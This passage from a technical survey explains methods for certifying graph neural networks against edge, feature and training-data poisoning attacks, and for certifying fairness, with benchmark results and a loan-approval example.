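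The largest graph in the experiments was Yelp, a network of 45,954 online reviews used for fraud detection. GNNev had to encode only a small part of it for each prediction, because only nearby nodes can affect the result, and each of the 1,000 test nodes had between 2 and 200 nodes within three steps. Classifying a whole graph requires encoding every node. In ENZYMES, a set of protein graphs with 33 nodes on average, GNNev solved only 152 of 600 cases within the 300-second limit per case with five deletions allowed.

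The guarantee also depends on which edges the attacker may change. Liu and colleagues picked one missing edge per node at random and let the attacker add only those edges. A node in Cora has about 2,700 possible new neighbours, so a proof about one of them covers only a small fraction of the possible additions. Allowing many more would slow GNNev down considerably.

Feature changes gave more practical results. One feature in a graph of Amazon reviewers is the length of the username, which a fraudster can choose freely. Changing it to some value between 1 and 10 altered 29 per cent of the test predictions of a network with mean aggregation. For the most influential single feature across Amazon and Yelp, the share was 76 per cent.

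### Fast solvers that may answer "unknown"

Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, do without a general-purpose solver. Their tool, Roblight, marks every edge that the attacker may change as undecided and then runs two quick tests:

1. It evaluates the GNN on the graph closest to the original that fits the decisions made so far. If the prediction has changed, Roblight has found an attack.
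2. It computes a lower and an upper bound on every node's values, layer by layer, for all ways of settling the undecided edges. If the predicted class stays ahead throughout these ranges, no attack exists on this branch of the search.

The tests take little time, but both may return "unknown". When they do, Roblight picks one undecided edge and examines two smaller problems, one with the edge and one without it. This search makes the final answer exact, because once every edge is decided, there is only one graph left to evaluate.

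In the example with a budget of one, Ana's three possible edges start out undecided. If the budget is ignored, the lowest possible total is zero, reached by keeping her own 1.0, dropping Ben and Carla, and adding Dev. This bound is too low to show whether the approval is safe. Roblight might then split the problem into two cases, with and without the edge to Dev. If the edge is absent, the total is at least 1.0. If it is present, adding it has used up the budget and the total is 0.8. The approval is safe in both cases, so it is certified.

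Lu and colleagues tested four-layer networks on Cora, allowing 1, 2, 5 or 10 edge deletions per node. Cora has 2,708 nodes, so there were 10,832 cases for each way of combining neighbours. The average times cover only the cases that each tool finished within 300 seconds.

| Neighbours combined by | Roblight: cases solved | Average time | GNNev: cases solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10,826 | 0.22 s | 8,122 | 23.3 s |
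| Maximum | 10,813 | 0.36 s | 7,092 | 93.6 s |
| Mean | 10,832 | 0.11 s | 7,473 | 24.0 s |

Roblight gets much of its speed from using the structure of a GNN. It decides edges near the target node first, because they affect that node's value in more layers, and it recomputes only the values that a decision can change. For the networks with sums, the average time on a set of easier cases rose from 0.002 to 0.048 seconds without the rule that nearby edges come first, and to 5.1 seconds without all such improvements.

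Roblight can also find the exact number of deletions that each prediction withstands. For the network with sums on Cora, deleting one well-chosen edge changed the prediction for 580 nodes, or 21 per cent, and another 349 withstood one deletion but not two. No number of deletions changed the prediction for 1,447 nodes, some of which may have had no incoming edges to delete. The remaining nodes withstood between two and seven deletions, apart from 17 for which the search ran out of time.

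Roblight is faster than GNNev, but it handles only changes to edges, while GNNev also handles changes to features. Liu and colleagues add that Roblight cannot produce a proof for a separate program to check, whereas methods based on a general solver can in principle. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and Roblight's search can double in length with each additional undecided edge. All the node-classification experiments on Roblight allowed only edge deletions, so they don't test the added edges that most attacks rely on.

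### Tracking sets of values

Reachability analysis passes a whole set of possible inputs through the network at once. Suppose Ana's credit score lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and Ben's between 0.7 and 0.9. In the GCN example, Ana's value after one layer lies between 0.74 and 0.92. If the bank approves everyone above 0.5, this proves she gets the loan for every combination of scores in the two ranges.

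Separate ranges become loose over several layers because they don't record that two quantities depend on the same score. If one unit outputs Ana's score and another outputs its negative, their sum is always zero, but adding the two ranges gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a verification tool that tracks these dependencies. It represents a set of possible values as a central point plus variable multiples of several fixed directions, with linear limits on the multiples. It can compute exactly how averaging over neighbours and multiplying by weights change this set. At each ReLU, it may use a slightly larger set than the exact one, so the analysis can end without an answer.

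For GNNs, NNV3 covers uncertainty in node features and in edge features, such as the properties of a power line, but it does not cover added or deleted edges. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on three GNN architectures that predict voltages, using ten instances of a 24-node model power grid for each. The aim was to prove that the predicted voltages stay within safe limits. They call the test a demonstration of feasibility rather than a study of scale.

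### Certificates against poisoned training data

All the methods described so far assume that the attacker acts after training. If the attacker can change the training data, a certificate has to cover every model that training might produce. Deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced for images in 2021, makes this manageable by splitting the data into separate parts, training one model on each, and combining their predictions by vote. A changed item belongs to only one part, so it can affect only one vote.

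Suppose 50 models vote to approve Ana and 24 vote to refuse her. Each change can at worst turn one approval into a refusal, which narrows the lead of 26 by two. After 13 such changes, the vote is tied at 37 to 37. The decision therefore withstands 13 changes if ties go to approval and 12 if they go to refusal. With $k$ parts, no prediction can withstand more than $k/2$ changes, so certifying a prediction against many changes requires many parts.

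*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to graphs. Each changed training label or edge counts as one change, and moving an edge counts as two. A fixed formula assigns each label to a part using only the features of its node, and each edge using only the features of the two nodes it connects, so an attacker cannot reshuffle all the parts by adding one edge. Because the assignment depends on the features, the certificate does not cover an attacker who alters them. The guarantee also covers edges changed at prediction time, because each model uses only its own part of the graph for prediction as well as training.

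Plain splitting works for images because the training sets are large. Dividing 50,000 training images into 1,000 parts leaves 50 for each model, and the vote is certifiably correct for half of the test images even if an attacker changes 392 labels. Cora-ML has only 843 training labels in seven classes. Dividing them into 80 parts leaves about ten labels per model, and the vote of the GCNs is only about 40 per cent accurate, compared with 79 per cent for one GCN trained on all the labels. With 100 parts, accuracy falls to just over 20 per cent.

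Splitting the edges causes a similar problem. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so splitting them into 800 parts leaves each model with about ten edges among 2,810 nodes. With more than about 30 parts, the vote is less accurate than a perceptron that uses no edges.

### Filling in the missing labels and edges

Gosch and colleagues fill each part with predicted data before training the final model. For labels, they first spread the few known labels along the edges and keep the 50 most confident results in each class. They then train a GNN on these labels and add its most confident predictions. For edges, they train a GNN on the sparse part and connect pairs of nodes that it confidently puts in the same class. They often add many times more edges than the original graph contains. Each part's additions depend only on that part, so one changed label or edge still affects only one vote.

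The additions brought the accuracy of the vote back to between 70 and 80 per cent in most experiments. To see how much of that accuracy survives an attack, one can use certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose prediction is both correct and provably unchanged. On a version of Cora-ML with only two classes, Gosch and colleagues compared their method with LabelCert, an exact method for networks of infinite width:

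| Share of labels changed | Certified accuracy, voting method | Certified accuracy, LabelCert |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5% | 68.7% |
| 10% | 36.2% | 32.6% |

The methods are about equally strong here, although the first figure for voting had a standard deviation of 18 points between runs. Voting's main advantage is that it also works on larger graphs. LabelCert can handle at most one or two hundred training labels, whereas the voting method certified predictions against changed labels in a citation graph with 169,343 papers. The voting method's certificate against changed edges did not scale that far, because predicting new edges takes too long on large or dense graphs.

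When an attacker may change both labels and edges, the data become too sparse on the smaller graphs. The researchers could divide them into only about ten parts, and hardly any prediction withstood even one change. The method also assumes that neighbours usually belong to the same class. In tests on synthetic graphs, it began to help when 60 per cent of edges joined nodes of the same class and worked well when more than 70 per cent did, compared with 81 per cent in Cora.

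Nobody yet knows how much more robust the vote is than its certificate guarantees. An attack designed for an ordinary GCN barely reduced the accuracy of the vote with 800 parts, but an attack designed for the vote might reduce it more. Gosch and colleagues know of no established way to build such an attack.

### What a certificate has to beat

Because a perceptron ignores edges, its certified accuracy against edge changes equals its ordinary accuracy for any budget. A certificate for a GNN is useful only if the GNN's certified accuracy is higher than the perceptron's accuracy, and Gosch and colleagues omit all results below that level from their plots.

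The line is high on the usual test graphs. These are the accuracies on unaltered data in their experiments, where APPNP is a GNN that spreads a perceptron's predictions over the graph:

| Graph | Perceptron | GCN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| Pubmed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

Certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, so on Citeseer this GCN would score below the perceptron even with a perfect certificate. On Cora-ML, a vote with 80 per cent accuracy could beat the perceptron by at most six points, and the lead shrinks as the budget grows. PGNNCert, an earlier voting certificate from 2025, scored below the perceptron on every graph where Gosch and colleagues tested it. Their own method beat it, as long as the graph was split into enough parts to certify more than a few changes.

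Roblight's results allow a rough version of the same test. With two deletions allowed, the predictions for 929 of Cora's 2,708 nodes were not safe, so at most 66 per cent could be both correct and certified, compared with the perceptron's 68 per cent. The two studies divided the data differently, and Lu and colleagues had not trained their GNN to be robust, so a better GNN might well beat the perceptron. But a tool that solves almost every case exactly can still show that a particular GNN is not worth using against an attacker who deletes edges.

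Smoothing can also make a GNN behave much like a perceptron, which uses no edges. To certify a prediction against more added edges, smoothing must randomly delete more of the real ones, until the GNN has almost none left to use.

The comparison applies only to edges. A perceptron is as vulnerable as any other model to changed features, and poisoned labels can make its predictions wrong too. It also cannot use the information in a genuine new edge.

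On the bail and credit defaulter graphs, the perceptron outperformed the GCNs that Qian and colleagues trained, even without an attack, so no certificate against edge changes could have made the GCNs the better models.

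## Can fairness itself be certified?

Existing methods can certify that a GNN's demographic parity gap will stay below a limit when an attacker changes a few edges and features. For ordinary neural networks, solvers can also prove individual fairness, though mostly for small models. But no published method appears to certify that two similar nodes will keep receiving similar outcomes when edges change.

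### ELEGANT

A parity gap depends on everyone's predictions at once, so a certificate for one person's prediction cannot limit it. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, turn the gap into a yes-or-no question. Their framework, ELEGANT, adds an indicator to a trained GNN $f$:

$$g(A,X) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(f(A,X)) < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

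Here $\pi$ is a measure of bias over the test nodes, such as the parity gap, and $\eta$ is a limit the bank chooses. Because $g$ has only two possible values, randomized smoothing can certify it in the same way it certifies a predicted class.

The attacker acts after training, knows the whole model, and can alter only the features and edges of certain vulnerable nodes. ELEGANT adds noise to those same nodes in two nested votes:

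1. Flip each possible edge of the vulnerable nodes with probability $1-\beta$ to get a noisy graph.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the vulnerable nodes' features many times, and find the majority value of $g$ on this graph.
3. Repeat both steps for many noisy graphs, and take the majority of the results.

The experiments used 200 noisy graphs with 150 versions of the features for each, so a certificate took 30,000 runs of the GNN.

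Features and edges have separate budgets. Each noisy graph has its own safe radius for features, and the feature budget $\epsilon_X$ is the smallest of these radii. For example, if $\sigma = 0.5$ and $g$ is 1 in 90 per cent of the versions of one graph and 80 per cent of the versions of another, the radii are 0.64 and 0.42. The budget $\epsilon_X$ is then 0.42. In theory, $\epsilon_X$ must be the smallest radius over every possible noisy graph, but ELEGANT checks only the 200 it has drawn, so its feature budget is an estimate. The edge budget $\epsilon_A$ is the largest number of edge flips for which the outer vote provably stays at 1.

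ELEGANT decides whom the bank should approve in a separate step after the vote. It collects the GNN's predictions on each noisy graph where the inner vote was 1, and uses the least biased set. Dong and colleagues reason that each set has less than a 50 per cent chance of having a bias above $\eta$. With ten sets, the probability that even the least biased one exceeds $\eta$ would then be below $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1 per cent.

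### Certification rates and attacks

The certification rate is the share of randomly drawn test sets for which ELEGANT issues a certificate. For a GCN, with all figures in per cent or percentage points, the results were:

| Graph | Certification rate | Parity gap, GCN → ELEGANT | Accuracy, GCN → ELEGANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 96.3 | 37.4 → 3.5 | 59.6 → 58.2 |
| Recidivism (bail) | 96.0 | 10.1 → 9.6 | 90.5 → 89.6 |
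| Credit defaulter | 92.7 | 11.1 → 7.3 | 65.8 → 65.2 |

The rates on these graphs ranged from 87 to 99 per cent across five architectures. Dong and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps partly to the noise and partly to choosing the least biased set of predictions.

These rates are easy to overestimate, partly because each test set contained 90 per cent of the available nodes, so any two sets shared about nine-tenths of their nodes. The statistical confidence was only 70 per cent. The rates also include certificates with tiny budgets. On the credit defaulter graph, which has 1.4 million edges, the settings with a reported accuracy suggest that no certificate covered more than two flips when $\beta$ was 0.8 or 0.9, or more than eight when it was 0.6.

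ELEGANT flips existing and missing edges at the same rate, unlike the smoothing method of Bojchevski and colleagues. With $\beta = 0.9$, a typical vulnerable node in the credit defaulter graph keeps about 86 of its 96 neighbours and gains about 3,000 random ones. This need not change the parity gap much, because only 5 per cent of nodes are vulnerable on German credit and 1 per cent on the other graphs, but predictions for the people those nodes represent may be close to arbitrary.

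For a test under attack, Dong and colleagues used the German credit graph and measured the gap in equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among people who deserve approval. They set $\eta$ 50 per cent above the plain GCN's gap on clean data. The attacks combined Hussain and colleagues' link injection with feature changes that followed the gradient. ELEGANT had the smallest gap of the four models under every attack, and its accuracy stayed close to the plain GCN's 58 per cent. The gaps for the other three models, in percentage points, were:

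| Edges flipped | Size of feature change | GCN | NIFTY | FairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 33.4 | 13.3 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 33.4 | 13.3 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 37.8 | 13.3 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 100 | 45.7 | 19.4 | 23.8 |

ELEGANT's certificates covered the three smaller attacks. The largest exceeded the certified budgets, but the gap still stayed below $\eta$.

However, $\eta$ was a generous limit. The plain GCN's gap averaged 35 points on clean data, which puts $\eta$ at just over 50, and even the largest attack raised the gap to only 45.7. Because no model reached the limit, the experiment is better evidence that ELEGANT has lower bias than that its certificate is valuable.

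The guarantee does not cover poisoned training data, and it applies to predictions chosen from noisy graphs, not to the bank's original GNN. It also does not protect individuals. Adding one edge could change which noisy graph has the smallest parity gap, and the bank would then switch to a different set of predictions. Two similar applicants who had both received loans might then get different decisions, even though the parity gap stayed within the limit.

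### Searching for an unfair pair

Individual fairness requires a comparison between two people. For ordinary networks, which process one person's features at a time, Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, join two copies of the network side by side. If $W$ is a layer's weight matrix, the joined layer multiplies a pair of inputs by

$$\begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0 & W \end{pmatrix}$$

Zero weights between the two copies of the network keep them separate, so one computes $h(x)$ and the other $h(x')$. A final unit outputs $|h(x) - h(x')|$, which is 1 if the two yes-or-no decisions differ. A solver looks for a pair of inputs that get different decisions even though each feature differs by at most $\delta_i$. If $\delta_i$ is zero for everything except gender, the solver tests whether gender alone can change a decision. If it proves that no such pair exists, the network is fair in this sense for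 every possible input, not just for the people in the data. As Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, this makes fairness a standard verification problem, so solvers built for robustness can handle it.

Khedr and Shoukry used networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons. They divided the possible inputs into parts according to features such as occupation, and counted the parts that contained no unfair pair. On the Adult income data, an ordinary network was fair in 6 per cent of the parts when small differences in numerical features were allowed. Adding a fairness penalty during training raised this to 100 per cent and lowered accuracy from 84.6 to 82.3 per cent. On law-school data, the share rose only from 7 to 52 per cent, and accuracy fell from 87.6 to 79.9 per cent.

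The penalty limits the difference between any two people's scores, whether or not they are similar. It reaches zero only if everyone gets the same score, so in practice the solver has to provide the proof after training. Checking only near the training examples is not enough either, since one network had no unfair pair near any of them but was fair in only 66 per cent of the parts.

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) presents PyFair, a tool that uses a similar double network. It runs the network on one pair, records which ReLU units are active, and uses a solver to find a pair that activates a different combination. PyFair found unfair pairs in 15 of 17 benchmark networks. It also found an unfair pair in each of three networks retrained with other researchers' methods to reduce bias, although random tests had detected discrimination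 in only 1 to 3 per cent of cases.

Proving that no unfair pair exists took much longer. Huang and colleagues made five networks fair by disconnecting the sensitive attribute, but PyFair proved only two of them fair within 30 minutes. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) reduces the work by splitting the possible inputs into parts and pruning the network separately for each part.

Verifying an unfair network does not make it fairer, as *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses bounds to repair unfair networks. The method computes the range of outputs the network can produce for everyone similar to a given person, then adjusts the weights until all these people provably get the same decision. The guarantee covers only the people chosen for the repair and those similar to them.

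### Certifying a range of populations

A proof of individual fairness for every possible input must cover people who will never apply for a loan, such as a three-year-old billionaire seeking one for a small business. Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023) give this example in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*. They note that methods attempting such proofs handle networks with only a few dozen hidden neurons, and that training one network with 32 took up to 12 hours on several graphics processors.

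They instead certify average fairness for the observed population and all populations close to it. Let $I(f,x,\delta)$ be the largest difference between the output for $x$ and the output for anyone within fair distance $\delta$ of $x$. The requirement is

$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,\hat{P}) \le \gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[I(f,x,\delta)\right] \le \epsilon$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the observed population. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance $W$ is the smallest average change in people's features that turns one population into the other. With $\gamma = 0.1$, everyone's features could move by 0.1, or a tenth of the people could move by 1 while the rest stayed the same.

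Wicker and colleagues bound $I$ for one person by enclosing all similar people in a box and passing the range of each feature through the network. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. To cover other populations, they enlarge each person's box by an amount $\varphi_i$ and search for the enlargements, within a limit set by $\gamma$, that make the average bound largest.

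The result is a certificate only if the search finds the true maximum. The search can miss it even when each bound grows steadily with its box, which is the property Wicker and colleagues use to argue that the maximum can be found. Suppose two people's bounds are $\varphi_1^2$ and $2\varphi_2^2$, and the enlargements $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ may add up to at most 1. At $\varphi_1 = 1$, the bounds sum to 1 and every small adjustment lowers that sum, so a search could stop there, although $\varphi_2 = 1$ gives a sum of 2.

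The method trained networks with up to 4,096 neurons in less than an hour on a laptop, though the main experiments used two layers of 256. On US census data about income, a network trained without the gender column was 82.0 per cent accurate, but its bound was 1.0, which guarantees nothing. SenSR, the robust training method described earlier, lowered the bound only to 0.995. The strictest of the new training methods lowered it to 0.042, but accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent. Because the bound is an average, even 0.042 would allow about 4 per cent of people to face the largest possible difference in output.

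These certificates do not carry over directly to a GNN because they treat each person's output as a function of that person's features alone. In a graph, a change in Ben's features also alters Ana's output.

### Deleting a person from a trained model

*GUIC* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2026) addresses individual fairness on graphs under a different change, the deletion of a person's data. When a client asks a bank to delete their data, the bank wants to remove the client's influence from a trained model without retraining it. A fairness penalty then loses every pair that included this client, so the remaining people's outcomes can diverge. In the paper's example, three similar applicants all pay 7 per cent interest, but after one applicant's data is deleted, the other two pay 6 and 8 per cent.

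GUIC tries to restore each node's local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a difference in prediction and a difference in input among similar nodes. It works as follows:

1. Estimate how the deletion changes the scores of other nodes.
2. Put a substitute for the deleted client into the similarity matrix. Its features are the client's own, minus the component that most affected the loss, plus a little noise.
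3. Change the weights to remove the client's influence on predictions and restore the fairness penalty. Choose the size of the fairness correction so that the local Lipschitz constant returns to its earlier level.
4. Add Gaussian noise to the weights.

The noise provides a privacy guarantee called certified unlearning. For any set of possible weights, the probability that GUIC produces weights in the set is at most $e^\epsilon$ times the probability for a model retrained without the client, plus a small $\delta$. The same bound holds with the two models exchanged. For fairness, Wang and colleagues bound how much bias changes after a deletion, using a graph model without nonlinearities.

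Adding the noise after the Lipschitz step weakens the fairness guarantee. If a node's score is $z_i^\top w$, adding noise $b$ to the weights changes the difference between two nodes' scores by $(z_i - z_j)^\top b$. The released model can therefore have a larger local Lipschitz constant than the one GUIC restored. For a method meant to delete a person's data, the substitute also removes little of it. The bail graph has 18 features, so the substitute keeps the deleted person's data along 17 of 18 directions, apart from the noise.

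In experiments, GUIC preserved fairness much better than other fast deletion methods. The table gives a ranking measure of individual fairness, where higher is better:

| Graph | Original model | Retrained | Best other fast method | GUIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism (bail) | 74.5 | 72.8 | 57.4 | 71.7 |
| Pokec-z | 68.0 | 67.4 | 49.0 | 65.8 |
| Pokec-n | 64.3 | 63.3 | 43.8 | 61.1 |

GUIC ran at least three times as fast as retraining, with accuracy between 0.1 and 2.9 points lower. But the bank knows about each deletion and can repair the model afterwards. A certificate against an attacker must cover every change within the budget, because the bank doesn't know which one the attacker will make.

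### Why pairs of nodes are harder

Xu and colleagues' bound for GFairHint covers pairs of nodes, but only under the assumptions that the similarity graph is fixed and no edges change. Changing an edge can alter the two nodes' outputs and also how similar the nodes are. For example, *Unraveling Privacy Risks of Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) measures fairness with the Jaccard index, which depends on the neighbours two nodes share.

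In the earlier example, Fay and Gus each had Hana as their only neighbour, so their Jaccard similarity is 1. When Fay co-signs a loan with Ike, the difference between her score and Gus's grows from 0 to 0.42, and their similarity falls to ½. InFoRM's condition limits the squared difference between their scores to $\epsilon/S_{ij}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 0.1 for the old similarity and 0.2 for the new one. The squared difference is now 0.18, so the scores violate the condition if the bank keeps the original similarity matrix but satisfy it if the bank recomputes the matrix. Keeping the original makes sense if someone forged the edge, but a genuine loan might be a good reason to treat Fay differently.

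If the similarity matrix is fixed, two robustness certificates can provide a limited fairness certificate. Suppose a bank approves both Fay and Gus and can prove that each approval withstands any two edge changes in the graph, so both would still receive the same decision. Certifying both approvals is stricter than fairness requires, because refusing both would also treat them alike. It also does not cover differences in their scores, which matter if the bank uses scores to set interest rates.

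An exact solver could instead search for an edge change that makes the two decisions differ. If similarity depends on edges, the solver would also have to check that the pair still counts as similar after the change. Certifying a whole graph this way would require checking every pair of nodes, including pairs that become similar only because of the attack. ELEGANT could avoid checking each pair by using the InFoRM bias as its measure $\pi$, but that bias is a total over all pairs, so limiting it would still allow a large difference between two particular people.
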